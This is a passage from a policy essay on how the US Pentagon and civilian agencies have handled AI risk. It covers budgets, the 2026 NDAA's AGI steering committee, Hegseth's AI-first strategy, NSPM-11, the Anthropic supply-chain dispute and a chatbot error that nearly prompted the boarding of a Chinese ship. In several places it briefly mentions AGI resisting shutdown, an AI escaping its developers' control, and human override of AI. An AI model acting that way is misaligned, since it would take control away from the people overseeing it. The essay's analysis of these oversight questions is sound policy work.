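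Military and civilian spending on AI was much closer at first. For fiscal year 2020, the Trump administration asked Congress for about $927 million for AI at the Pentagon and $974 million for AI research at civilian agencies. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Pentagon's included money for using AI and neither covered secret programs. But they don't suggest a large military lead when DARPA and IARPA were starting their programs on AI's weaknesses. The gap opened later, and for 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

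The Pentagon also has less expertise than its budget suggests. In 2022 it gave one office the job of overseeing the responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that congressional auditors found the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. By then, Britain's AI Security Institute, in a civilian ministry with a tiny fraction of the money, had hired more than 100 technical staff.

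The Pentagon no longer leads in building AI. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the department should use commercial innovation instead of competing with it. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Written Statement for the Record* that the leading AI companies had raised more than $120 billion in 2025. A department that buys models from these companies will often learn about the models' faults from the seller.

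Money explains the size of the military's research programs on unreliable AI, but not their subject. In the 1960s ARPA paid for more AI research than anyone else, yet it funded no known work on losing control of intelligent machines. The State Department commissioned its report on that danger for $250,000, a sum almost any agency could have afforded.

### Mandate

American regulators get their powers from laws about particular products and industries. The Food and Drug Administration can review AI in a medical device, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order the recall of a self-driving car. Neither has the power to inspect a general-purpose model on the grounds that somebody might use it to design a pathogen. The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to apply old laws to new problems. In 2022 it held that agencies need clear permission from Congress for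 rules of vast economic and political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

A defense ministry has to protect the country from threats, and almost anything can count as one, so its officials may feel free to study a danger that a regulator would consider outside its responsibilities.

President Biden's 2023 executive order is good evidence for this explanation, because the White House had to use a defense law to make AI companies report to the Commerce Department. The European Commission's experience also supports it, since the Commission gained power over such models only after legislators passed a law covering them.

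Three US civilian bodies had broad enough mandates to start work on catastrophic AI risk earlier than they did, since officials do not need regulatory powers to study a danger or name it in public. The White House science office is not confined to any industry, and it considered superintelligence in 2016 but set it aside. NIST writes standards for every kind of AI, and Homeland Security has had a legal duty to assess global catastrophes since 2022.

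The Pentagon also has little authority over an American company whose model behaves dangerously, because its mandate covers foreign enemies and its own forces. An AGI that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco would threaten national security, but it is not obvious that the secretary of defense would lead the response.

Presidents can redraw these boundaries. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Clayton shares the leadership of Trump's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a civilian regulator. But the task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence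 Force* (Stan, 2026), so its members still depend on the legal powers of their own agencies.

The explanation works better in a more modest form, in which agencies prepare for accidents they would have to answer for. If a Pentagon weapon kills the wrong people, the Pentagon is responsible and can fix the problem by giving orders to its own staff. This accounts for Directive 3000.09 and the changes to the nuclear warning system after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. It also explains why the military did so little about the misuse of commercial models, which it did not own.

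### Matheny's career

A few people who already worried about human extinction took jobs in national security and may have introduced the subject to the institutions they joined. Jason Matheny is the best-known example. He had a background in public health and economics and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he entered government. His 2007 paper *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* argued that even if the chance of extinction is very low, preventing it could have a high expected value because it would save all future generations.

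One of the people who did most to bring the subject of extinction into American security circles had reached it through cost-benefit reasoning, which would be familiar to a civilian economist, rather than through worst-case planning.

Matheny joined IARPA in 2009 and ran it from 2015 to 2018. Under him, IARPA commissioned Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's Harvard study. He served on the National Security Commission on AI and in 2019 became the founding director of CSET at Georgetown. In 2021 he moved to the Biden White House to work on technology and national security, and in July 2022 he became president of RAND. Jeff Alstott, who started IARPA's TrojAI program, also moved to the White House and then to RAND.

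### Philanthropic money and its critics

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, paid for much of this work. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It launched CSET with $55 million over five years, and by the end of 2021 its grants to the center totaled about $100 million. In 2017 it gave CNAS money for Richard Danzig's outreach to officials on technological risk. In 2023 it gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity.

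The first grant to CSET averaged $11 million a year, slightly more than the US government now spends on its center for testing advanced AI. A foundation with a strong view about AI could therefore have as much influence as a federal agency on what Washington read.

In late 2023 Politico published a series of articles on Open Philanthropy's influence, including one reporting that RAND had helped draft the reporting requirements in Biden's executive order. Some critics complained that the foundation's money was steering officials toward speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias and fraud. Others suspected that strict rules would protect the leading AI companies from smaller competitors. They pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Until December 2023, Matheny was a member of the trust that helps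 choose Anthropic's board.

The same month, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee raised a related concern in a letter to NIST. They wrote that much AI safety research had not been through proper outside review, and asked how the agency would choose which groups to fund for its new institute. Politico had reported that RAND was likely to be one of those groups.

RAND replied that it protects its research from funders' influence and has its work reviewed before publication. According to a recording that Politico obtained, Matheny told staff that the National Security Council, the Pentagon and Homeland Security were worried about catastrophic risk from AI and had asked RAND for analysis. If they had, the foundation was paying for analysis that officials already wanted. But officials often learn what to ask for from the experts around them, and some of those experts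 had come from the same small network, so this doesn't settle who influenced whom.

The grants also did not produce uniform alarm about AI. Much of CSET's early research was about China, computer chips and the supply of skilled workers. A defense official could use all of that research without believing that people might lose control of an AI system.

RAND left superintelligence out of its 2018 study of nuclear war, but by 2025 it was telling senators about AGI that resists being switched off. People and grants help explain that change. They explain much less of the difference between defense and civilian bodies, because the same network was active in both. Open Philanthropy helped fund the National Science Foundation's safety program, and Paul Christiano went from alignment research to the Commerce Department. There is also no sign that the network contributed to Directive 3000.09.

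### Rivalry with China

Fear of China can lead officials to pay attention to AI even if they don't fear AI itself. A general who expects China to field better software will want forecasts, money and a plan, which can look to an outsider like preparation for the dangers of advanced AI.

Much American defense writing about AI fits this description. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI focused mostly on competition with China. The Senate Armed Services Committee opens its summary of the 2027 defense bill with an "axis of aggressors" and asks whether the century will be American-led. Stanley's testimony ends with an estimate that the Chinese state has put $150 billion to $300 billion into the energy and computing behind AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal investment. Stanley also told the subcommittee that AI had helped American forces strike more than 13,000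 targets in Operation Epic Fury and had cut targeting time "from days into seconds". Stanley presented this as an achievement, though critics of military AI have been warning about that kind of speed since the 1980s.

Rivalry is a poor explanation for any measure that slows the military down. Directive 3000.09 responded to concerns about American weapons and made them harder to approve. The European Union has the strictest law on advanced models but no comparable rivalry with China. When rivalry has affected safety policy, it has often been a reason to accept more risk, as in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy.

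### The defense bill

A subject can also look like a defense issue because legislators put it in the defense bill, which reliably passes. Congress has enacted a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than six decades, so a legislator with an idea about AI has a good reason to write it as an instruction to the Pentagon, even if another department would be better suited to it.

Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has come through the defense bill, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Standalone AI bills usually do worse. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed a 2025 bill against AI-generated child pornography as "introduced", even though few members of Congress would want to oppose it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence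 Act of 2026* (2026), whose first title covers the governance of the most capable models, was a discussion draft that month. Exceptions include the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes.

Lawmakers used defense bills to address catastrophic risks before they turned to AI. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, was first proposed as an amendment to a defense bill.

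Congress may have put AI provisions in the annual defense authorization bill because the bill was likely to pass, rather than because it trusted the Pentagon to deal with advanced AI. A count of AI laws could therefore overstate that trust. But the bill does not always favor the Pentagon, since Congress also used it to order NIST's risk framework and Homeland Security's assessment of catastrophes. The explanation also covers only American legislation, so it can't account for the Pentagon's own directive, Biden's executive order or anything in Europe.

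### How Congress ordered a committee on AGI

Several of these explanations apply to Section 1535 of the 2026 NDAA, which orders the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. The section began as a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025. Legislators changed it substantially before it became law in December, as a comparison of the U.S. Senate text with the AGORA copy of the final section shows.

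| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Safeguards | Ethical and policy guardrails | Also technical guardrails, a policy on reducing risk, and a study of how people could override AI |
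| Resources | What AGI would require, including new funding methods such as loans and purchase commitments | The money, staff and infrastructure that AI would require |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Rounds's bill was mainly a plan for adopting AGI and countering an enemy's AGI. The final version has a vaguer name, but it gives the committee more to do about safety. It added the duty to formulate a policy on "risk mitigation" and the question of whether people could override the machines.

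Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that lobbies on AI policy, says it helped shape both the House and Senate versions of the section, which negotiators then merged. This is weak evidence of how much difference the group made, because advocacy groups have an interest in claiming victories. ARI praises the committee as a way to prepare for AGI, and adds that the United States "will not fall behind in adopting the new technology". This suggests that people who want safety rules in a defense bill have learned to pair them with assurances that the country will stay competitive.

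There is no public sign that the Pentagon itself asked for the committee.

### What the committee has to do

The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, the assistant commandant of the Marine Corps, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's AI chief. The Pentagon could hardly assemble a more senior group. But the list omits the under secretary for policy, who is one of the officials who must approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. It also includes nobody from a civilian agency. The defense secretary may add other Pentagon officials.

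The committee must forecast how technologies that could lead to AGI will develop, and study what would happen if the military connected such systems to its networks. It must write a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems and a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI. It must also assess what adversaries are building and propose defenses.

Almost all of this concerns either the Pentagon's own AI or an enemy's. An American company's model that escaped its developers' control would not fit well into either category. Even in a law about AGI, the Pentagon's assignment stays within its usual mandate.

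The act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own. Kraus reports that in the same law, Congress authorized $150 million a year for two years to help the Treasury restrict American investment in sensitive technologies in China and other countries of concern. Legislators were more willing to authorize money for rivalry with China than for thinking about AGI.

Basumallik and colleagues expect that busy principals may hand the work to subordinates, who would write a report that satisfies Congress and postpone the difficult disagreements. Because the committee has to meet only once a quarter, it might meet three or four times before the report is due on January 31, 2027. The unclassified part of the report must be public. After the report is due, the committee continues until the end of 2027 with no further assignment. Basumallik and colleagues think this period could matter more than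 the report if Congress keeps asking questions.

### Whether the committee exists

The deadline for setting up the committee was April 1, 2026. A month earlier, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days. In the letter, he suggested six areas of work, all centered on China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

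One of the six is "rapid capability amplification", in which AI becomes so good at AI research that progress speeds up sharply, much as in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Banks asks whether it could give one country a lasting lead, how the United States would know if China was close, and how to detect secret data centers, for example by their power use or chip purchases. Governments would need the same detection methods to verify a treaty that limited AI, so research motivated by rivalry could still be useful for safety.

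Stanley's office has a seat on the committee by law. The written statement of May 14, six weeks after the deadline, says that the Pentagon's AI agents were helping staff meet legislative requirements faster, but it mentions neither the committee nor AGI.

As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the committee had been set up or had met, and no announcement had surfaced by early December. The Pentagon does not have to announce it, so the committee may be meeting in private. In November the department renamed Stanley's office the "Super Intelligence Office". According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the office's mission did not change.

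### Proposals for an AGI preparedness program

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a much more demanding measure for the 2027 defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's AI chief. Its staff would run war games about crises that AGI might cause, then write response plans covering government officials, AI companies and the owners of large computing clusters. They would also look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal authority to carry out those plans, which implies that its mandate might not be wide enough.

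Harrigan wanted the Pentagon to keep the most dangerous systems from spreading, possibly by borrowing from the rules that protect nuclear weapons secrets. The initiative would assess whether the department should lead its own project to build AGI in a secure facility. Such a project fits poorly with a preparedness program, since it might bring the danger closer.

The amendment also deals with expertise. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and they would spend periods of at least 90 days at AI companies and laboratories. Every general and admiral would take a course that included alignment and control. The Pentagon would report each year on how many of the initiative's posts it had filled, which is sensible given the vacancies in the office that oversees responsible AI.

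The Senate Armed Services Committee took up military AI more directly. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on June 10 the committee approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons that stress human judgment, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House version would require the Pentagon to identify the commander responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping each use of force that involves AI. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), by mid-October the full House had passed its bill and the Senate's was still the committee's version.

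These rules came after a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, described in Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). If the caution had come from military culture, legislators should not have had to press for it.

### Ranking the explanations

Mandate explains the most, if it means a department's responsibility for its own equipment rather than authority to study every threat. That reading fits the Pentagon's early rule on weapons, its neglect of commercial models, and Section 1535, in which Congress asked about AGI but kept the assignment close to the department's usual work.

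The defense bill ranks second because it accounts for much of the AI law the United States has passed since 2018, but it explains nothing abroad. Rivalry with China is third because it explains why so many defense officials now discuss AGI, but not why any of them would want to slow it down. People and philanthropic money rank fourth because they were also active on the civilian side, though they would rank first if the question were only why RAND began to write about loss of control. General wealth and expertise come last because the Pentagon had plenty of money in the decades when it ignored the subject, and it has left key posts empty since it began to engage.

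Better data could change this order. RAND's case is hard to interpret because Matheny arrived in July 2022, ChatGPT appeared that November and Open Philanthropy's large grants followed in 2023. It would help to compare RAND with other research institutes that serve the Pentagon but received no such grants. If they took up loss of control at about the same time, the cause was probably ChatGPT. For the defense bill, a researcher could trace AI proposals through successive drafts and count how many first named a civilian agency and ended up naming the Pentagon. Federal budgets would also have to separate AI safety spending from AI spending in general, which they mostly do not.

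The steering committee's report could help test the rivalry explanation. Congress asked about both the Pentagon's own systems and those of adversaries, so it will matter how thoroughly the report analyzes each.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons could stem from its responsibility for dangerous equipment or from a military habit of planning for the worst case. These explanations are hard to separate because both apply to the Pentagon. Some civilian agencies also run dangerous machines, such as the Federal Aviation Administration with its air traffic control computers and NASA with its spacecraft. If those agencies wrote equally strict rules for their own automated systems by about 2012, responsibility for equipment is enough to explain the directive. If they did not, military culture explains more of it.

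## Did early attention make the Pentagon more cautious?

Noticing the dangers of AI early has not made the Pentagon one of its more careful users. The Pentagon had a binding rule on autonomous weapons by 2012 and ethical principles for all its AI by 2020. But since January 2026, its leaders have ordered staff to adopt AI faster and have blacklisted a company that wanted limits on how the military used its models.

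### The responsible AI program

In February 2020, the defense secretary adopted five principles for military AI, requiring it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2021 memo turned these principles into six areas of work. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, published in 2022, divided that work into 64 tasks and assigned each to an office. Much of the work concerned tools and procedures for applying the principles from a system's design to its use.

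From the start, the program aimed to speed up the adoption of AI as well as encourage caution. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on October 14, 2026, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the program's history. According to the 2022 plan, troops hesitate to use systems they don't trust, so making AI trustworthy would get it adopted faster. This was a shrewd way to win support for safety work in a department that wanted more AI. But it also made that work easier to cut, because an official who decided that the reviews took more time than the trust saved could drop them without abandoning the program's stated goal.

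### What "imperfect alignment" meant

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed three memos on AI, data and innovation on January 9, 2026, and gave a speech about them three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the most important one, the six-page AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), he told every part of the military to become "AI-first".

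In a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the department should measure how quickly it learned and adopted new systems. In the sentence that critics quote, he then told the department it had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." He ended the paragraph by ordering the Pentagon's AI office to track how fast each priority project deploys its products.

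Hegseth's memo doesn't define "alignment." He may have meant what people who work on AI safety mean by it, which is getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intended. But elsewhere in the memo, "aligned" and "aligns" refer to agreement with government policy, and defense officials often use "alignment" to mean that all the offices involved have agreed on a plan. The sentence appears in a paragraph about cycle times, so it could mean only that staff should not wait for everyone to agree.

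The sentence is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon considered the risk of misaligned AI and decided to accept it. Even if Hegseth did mean misaligned models, he didn't estimate either risk or explain why he ranked them as he did.

The orders in the rest of the memo are better evidence of the Pentagon's priorities. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where staff had to remove obstacles to rapid fielding, and he told them to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement that was not in a statute. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could face budget cuts.

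Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute. The memo does not make clear whether the board could waive the directive's reviews, which already have their own waiver process.

Hegseth also redefined "Responsible AI". Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services had to allow "any lawful use". This part of the memo did not mention reliability or the ability to switch a system off, both central to the 2020 principles. The memo did not repeal those principles, but it ordered the AI office to align all existing policy with the new strategy.

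Congress set much longer deadlines for testing. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the 2026 defense policy law gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a powerful model used only by a small unit might escape the requirement. If the Pentagon meets Hegseth's 30-day target, it will have fielded many new models before the first assessments are due.

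When the Pentagon sets security rules for AI contractors, the same law requires it to weigh reducing security risks against slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with the strategy, in which speed seems to come before everything else. Legislators were asking the military for a cost-benefit analysis, the method that the worst-case planning hypothesis associates with civilian regulators.

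### What the auditors found

For its October 2026 review, GAO examined the department's guidance, consulted officials in the AI office and looked at examples of AI in use at selected services and agencies, including software that recognizes targets. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

According to Oliverio, the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by that month. This was only about a month after Hegseth's memo, so the memo probably did not cause most of the vacancies. The program seems to have been weak already when the push for speed began.

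GAO recommended that the AI chief address the staff shortage and define members' roles and how often they meet in the forum where different parts of the department discuss problems with responsible AI. These are basic recommendations for a program that had published its plan four years earlier. GAO also suggested that Congress order the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI. One was to set a timeline for determining which employees count as its AI workforce. The Pentagon replied in August 2024 with a plan to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

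The AI office has also lost some of its standing. Its chief reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, but now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who has led the campaign to adopt AI faster. The team that is supposed to find problems with military AI therefore works for an official who has a lot to lose from delays.

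If the Pentagon had grown more cautious as it learned more about AI, it would probably have kept more than three people in the central office. GAO's review does not show that the Pentagon's AI systems are unsafe, however. Individual services and program offices also test what they buy, and even a small central office can help by writing standards for them.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

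President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. It orders the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to give their staff the most advanced commercial models "without delay". It also gives the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review of the directive every year.

The White House memorandum requires more safety work than its reputation suggests. The AI that agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. Agencies must prioritize research on these properties, develop standard testing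 methods and plan a test range for national security AI, though the range depends on funding from Congress.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials writing separately for the Council on Foreign Relations gave the memo a cautious welcome. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thought it treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements rather than a trade-off. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, saw more continuity than change from President Biden's policy. He thought updating the directive made sense, depending on what the update contained, but questioned whether people would trust this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy.

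Civil liberties advocates were harsher. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

One provision could make a dangerous model harder to stop. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from a supplier who withdraws during an operation, and from hackers who break into the supplier. But the company that built a model may be the first to discover that it behaves badly. Under this rule, the company would have to persuade the government to act, whereas developers can now often fix a fault immediately with an update. The rule is safe only if the agency has people who can understand the company's warning and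 act on it quickly.

NSPM-11 also rescinded Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum and its associated guidance, which appears to include the framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions on nuclear weapons. The public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent ban, though Trump ordered a classified annex that might contain one. In December 2024, Congress had made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but that statement of policy is weaker than a ban.

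In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a measure to bar AI from making launch decisions. If it becomes law, it will be harder to undo than the 2024 ban, which lasted less than two years.

Congress has also been asking for more information about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must brief legislators within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 defense law also requires the Pentagon to notify them within 30 days of waiving the directive and to explain why, for which weapon and for how long. These reports may eventually show whether the review process restrains anyone, which Pentagon officials have avoided saying in public.

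### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's most public conflict over AI safety was with a supplier, Anthropic. In July 2025 it gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's Claude models were soon in use on classified networks. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarized reports that the military had used Claude, through the software company Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's usage rules prohibited using Claude to facilitate violence or develop weapons. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon would comment on any particular operation.

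Hegseth's strategy, published that same month, required contracts to allow any lawful use. Anthropic was willing to accept most military uses, but insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, because AI could combine scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said that, as far as the company knew, the two limits had not delayed any mission.

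Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to use Claude in either way. They objected to letting a company decide which lawful operations the military carried out. Unlike the president and Congress, the managers of an AI company are not elected, and a commander can't plan around a supplier who might object halfway through a war. Another company might also set much less reasonable limits than Anthropic's.

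Both sides had a serious point. A "lawful" standard places very few limits on autonomous weapons, because no American statute bans them and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the defense secretary can rewrite. Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place after such a change. But it would also have made the rule for a national army depend on one company's judgment, and the Pentagon could get around it by buying from someone else.

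Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to agree. Officials threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it cooperate. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the government would be calling the same product both dangerous and necessary, and he refused to drop the limits. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would make the supply-chain designation. Congress had created that label mainly for suppliers that an enemy could use to sabotage or spy on American systems.

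Within hours of Trump's ban on Anthropic, American forces began a major air attack on Iran with Claude's help. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used the model to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

The government had relied on two different laws, so in March Anthropic sued in both a federal court in California and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Later that month the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures challenged there, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for speaking out. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It had not ruled by September 11, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official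 Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Michael called the Washington case the more important one and said Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk.

NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is less clear, because it forbids companies to hold the power to block or disable a system, which is not quite the same as having a contractual promise that limits its use.

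The dispute is evidence against the idea that early attention made the Pentagon more cautious. It shows that officials would rather lose a leading supplier than accept an outside limit, even on uses they said they had no plans for. But that does not mean the Pentagon wanted to field weapons without human judgment.

It also showed how hard it is for the military to stop using a model. In September, more than six months after Trump's order, Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to finish by the end of the month. The Pentagon made this change for a political reason and faced no emergency, but if it learned that a widely used model was misaligned, it might need to remove the model in days.

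### Emil Michael on doom and cyber weapons

On September 10, 2026, Michael became one of the most senior defense officials to respond publicly to warnings of human extinction. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic two days earlier and written that people in the industry believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Michael told a defense conference in Washington that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". He grouped the fear of extinction with fears about unemployment and data centers, and attributed much of the alarm to "one well-written tweet". He thought the free market could help reduce the harms, along with cooperation among companies and with the government.

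His description of why people were afraid doesn't show whether they were right. The market is also an odd remedy for this danger, because Coxon had complained that companies were racing one another to build superintelligence.

But Michael did not dismiss every catastrophic risk from AI. At a Washington Post event on June 4, he expressed concern about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, citing Anthropic's Mythos model. He said companies had a responsibility to be careful about how people could turn their models into weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

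These two positions are compatible, since Michael was worried about misuse by enemies but not about loss of control. This is roughly what one would expect from Van Evera's account of military organizations, in which officials pay most attention to an enemy's strength. However, Michael is a civilian appointee from the technology industry, so his remarks are poor evidence about military culture.

In May, AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported that some officers sounded more cautious, including Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command. In August, Bradley praised AI for enabling missions that special forces could not have attempted years earlier. But he also warned that cheap AI tools were making leaders doubt what was true, as Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large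 conflict* (2026) reported.

### The Chinese ship

A few weeks later, CNN reported that Bradley's own command had been the source of a false alarm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

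*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the error passed through several steps. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report. Readers saw a familiar format and apparently took the contents for ordinary, checked intelligence. The military launched aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying evidence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

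Biddle (2026) made much larger claims about the episode in an Intercept article, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. He argued that the technology industry was preoccupied with imaginary disasters while a real one had nearly happened, and that the incident could have led to human extinction. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this story than for others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
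| A chatbot's error produced a false intelligence report | Four anonymous sources, according to CNN |
| The military prepared to intercept the ship | The same four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board, with aircraft already in the air | Two of the sources |
| The episode "almost started a war" | The opinion of one source |
| It could have led to human extinction | Biddle's own argument |

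The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so there is no official confirmation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination is also unknown. Neither Schuler nor The Straits Times mentions any reaction from China, whose government may not have known about the operation. For now, the incident is therefore better described as a near miss inside the American military that could have caused a crisis between the United States and China.

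Even a completed boarding would probably not have led to war. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, the inspectors found nothing, and a long diplomatic quarrel followed. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military office. The attack killed three people and set off protests in China, but did not lead to war. An armed boarding during the Iran war would have been more dangerous than the *Yinhe* inspection, which China had agreed to, but nuclear war would still have required several more bad decisions by both governments.

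Biddle is right, though, that the model had no secret goals and did not resist anyone, and that a person supervised it throughout. The chatbot made a mistake, people trusted it too much, and the mistake quickly reached people with weapons. Computer scientists had warned DARPA about that combination in 1984.

The episode also resembles the NORAD false alarm of 1979, because officers avoided disaster both times by going back to the original evidence. After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force moved its tests off the live warning computers. The equivalent today might be a rule that AI-written intelligence must be clearly labeled and a second analyst must check its sources before anyone acts on it. According to CNN, military and intelligence organizations follow different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover chatbots that advise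 analysts, because they are not weapons.

Nobody has shown that Hegseth's strategy caused the mistake. Analysts were using chatbots before January, and CNN's sources did not blame the memo. But a department that gives chatbots to three million people and measures success partly by usage should expect more errors of this kind.

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's AI center, made a similar complaint about targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. If he is right, the military was adding faster machines when it had fewer people able to catch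 their mistakes.

### The case for moving fast

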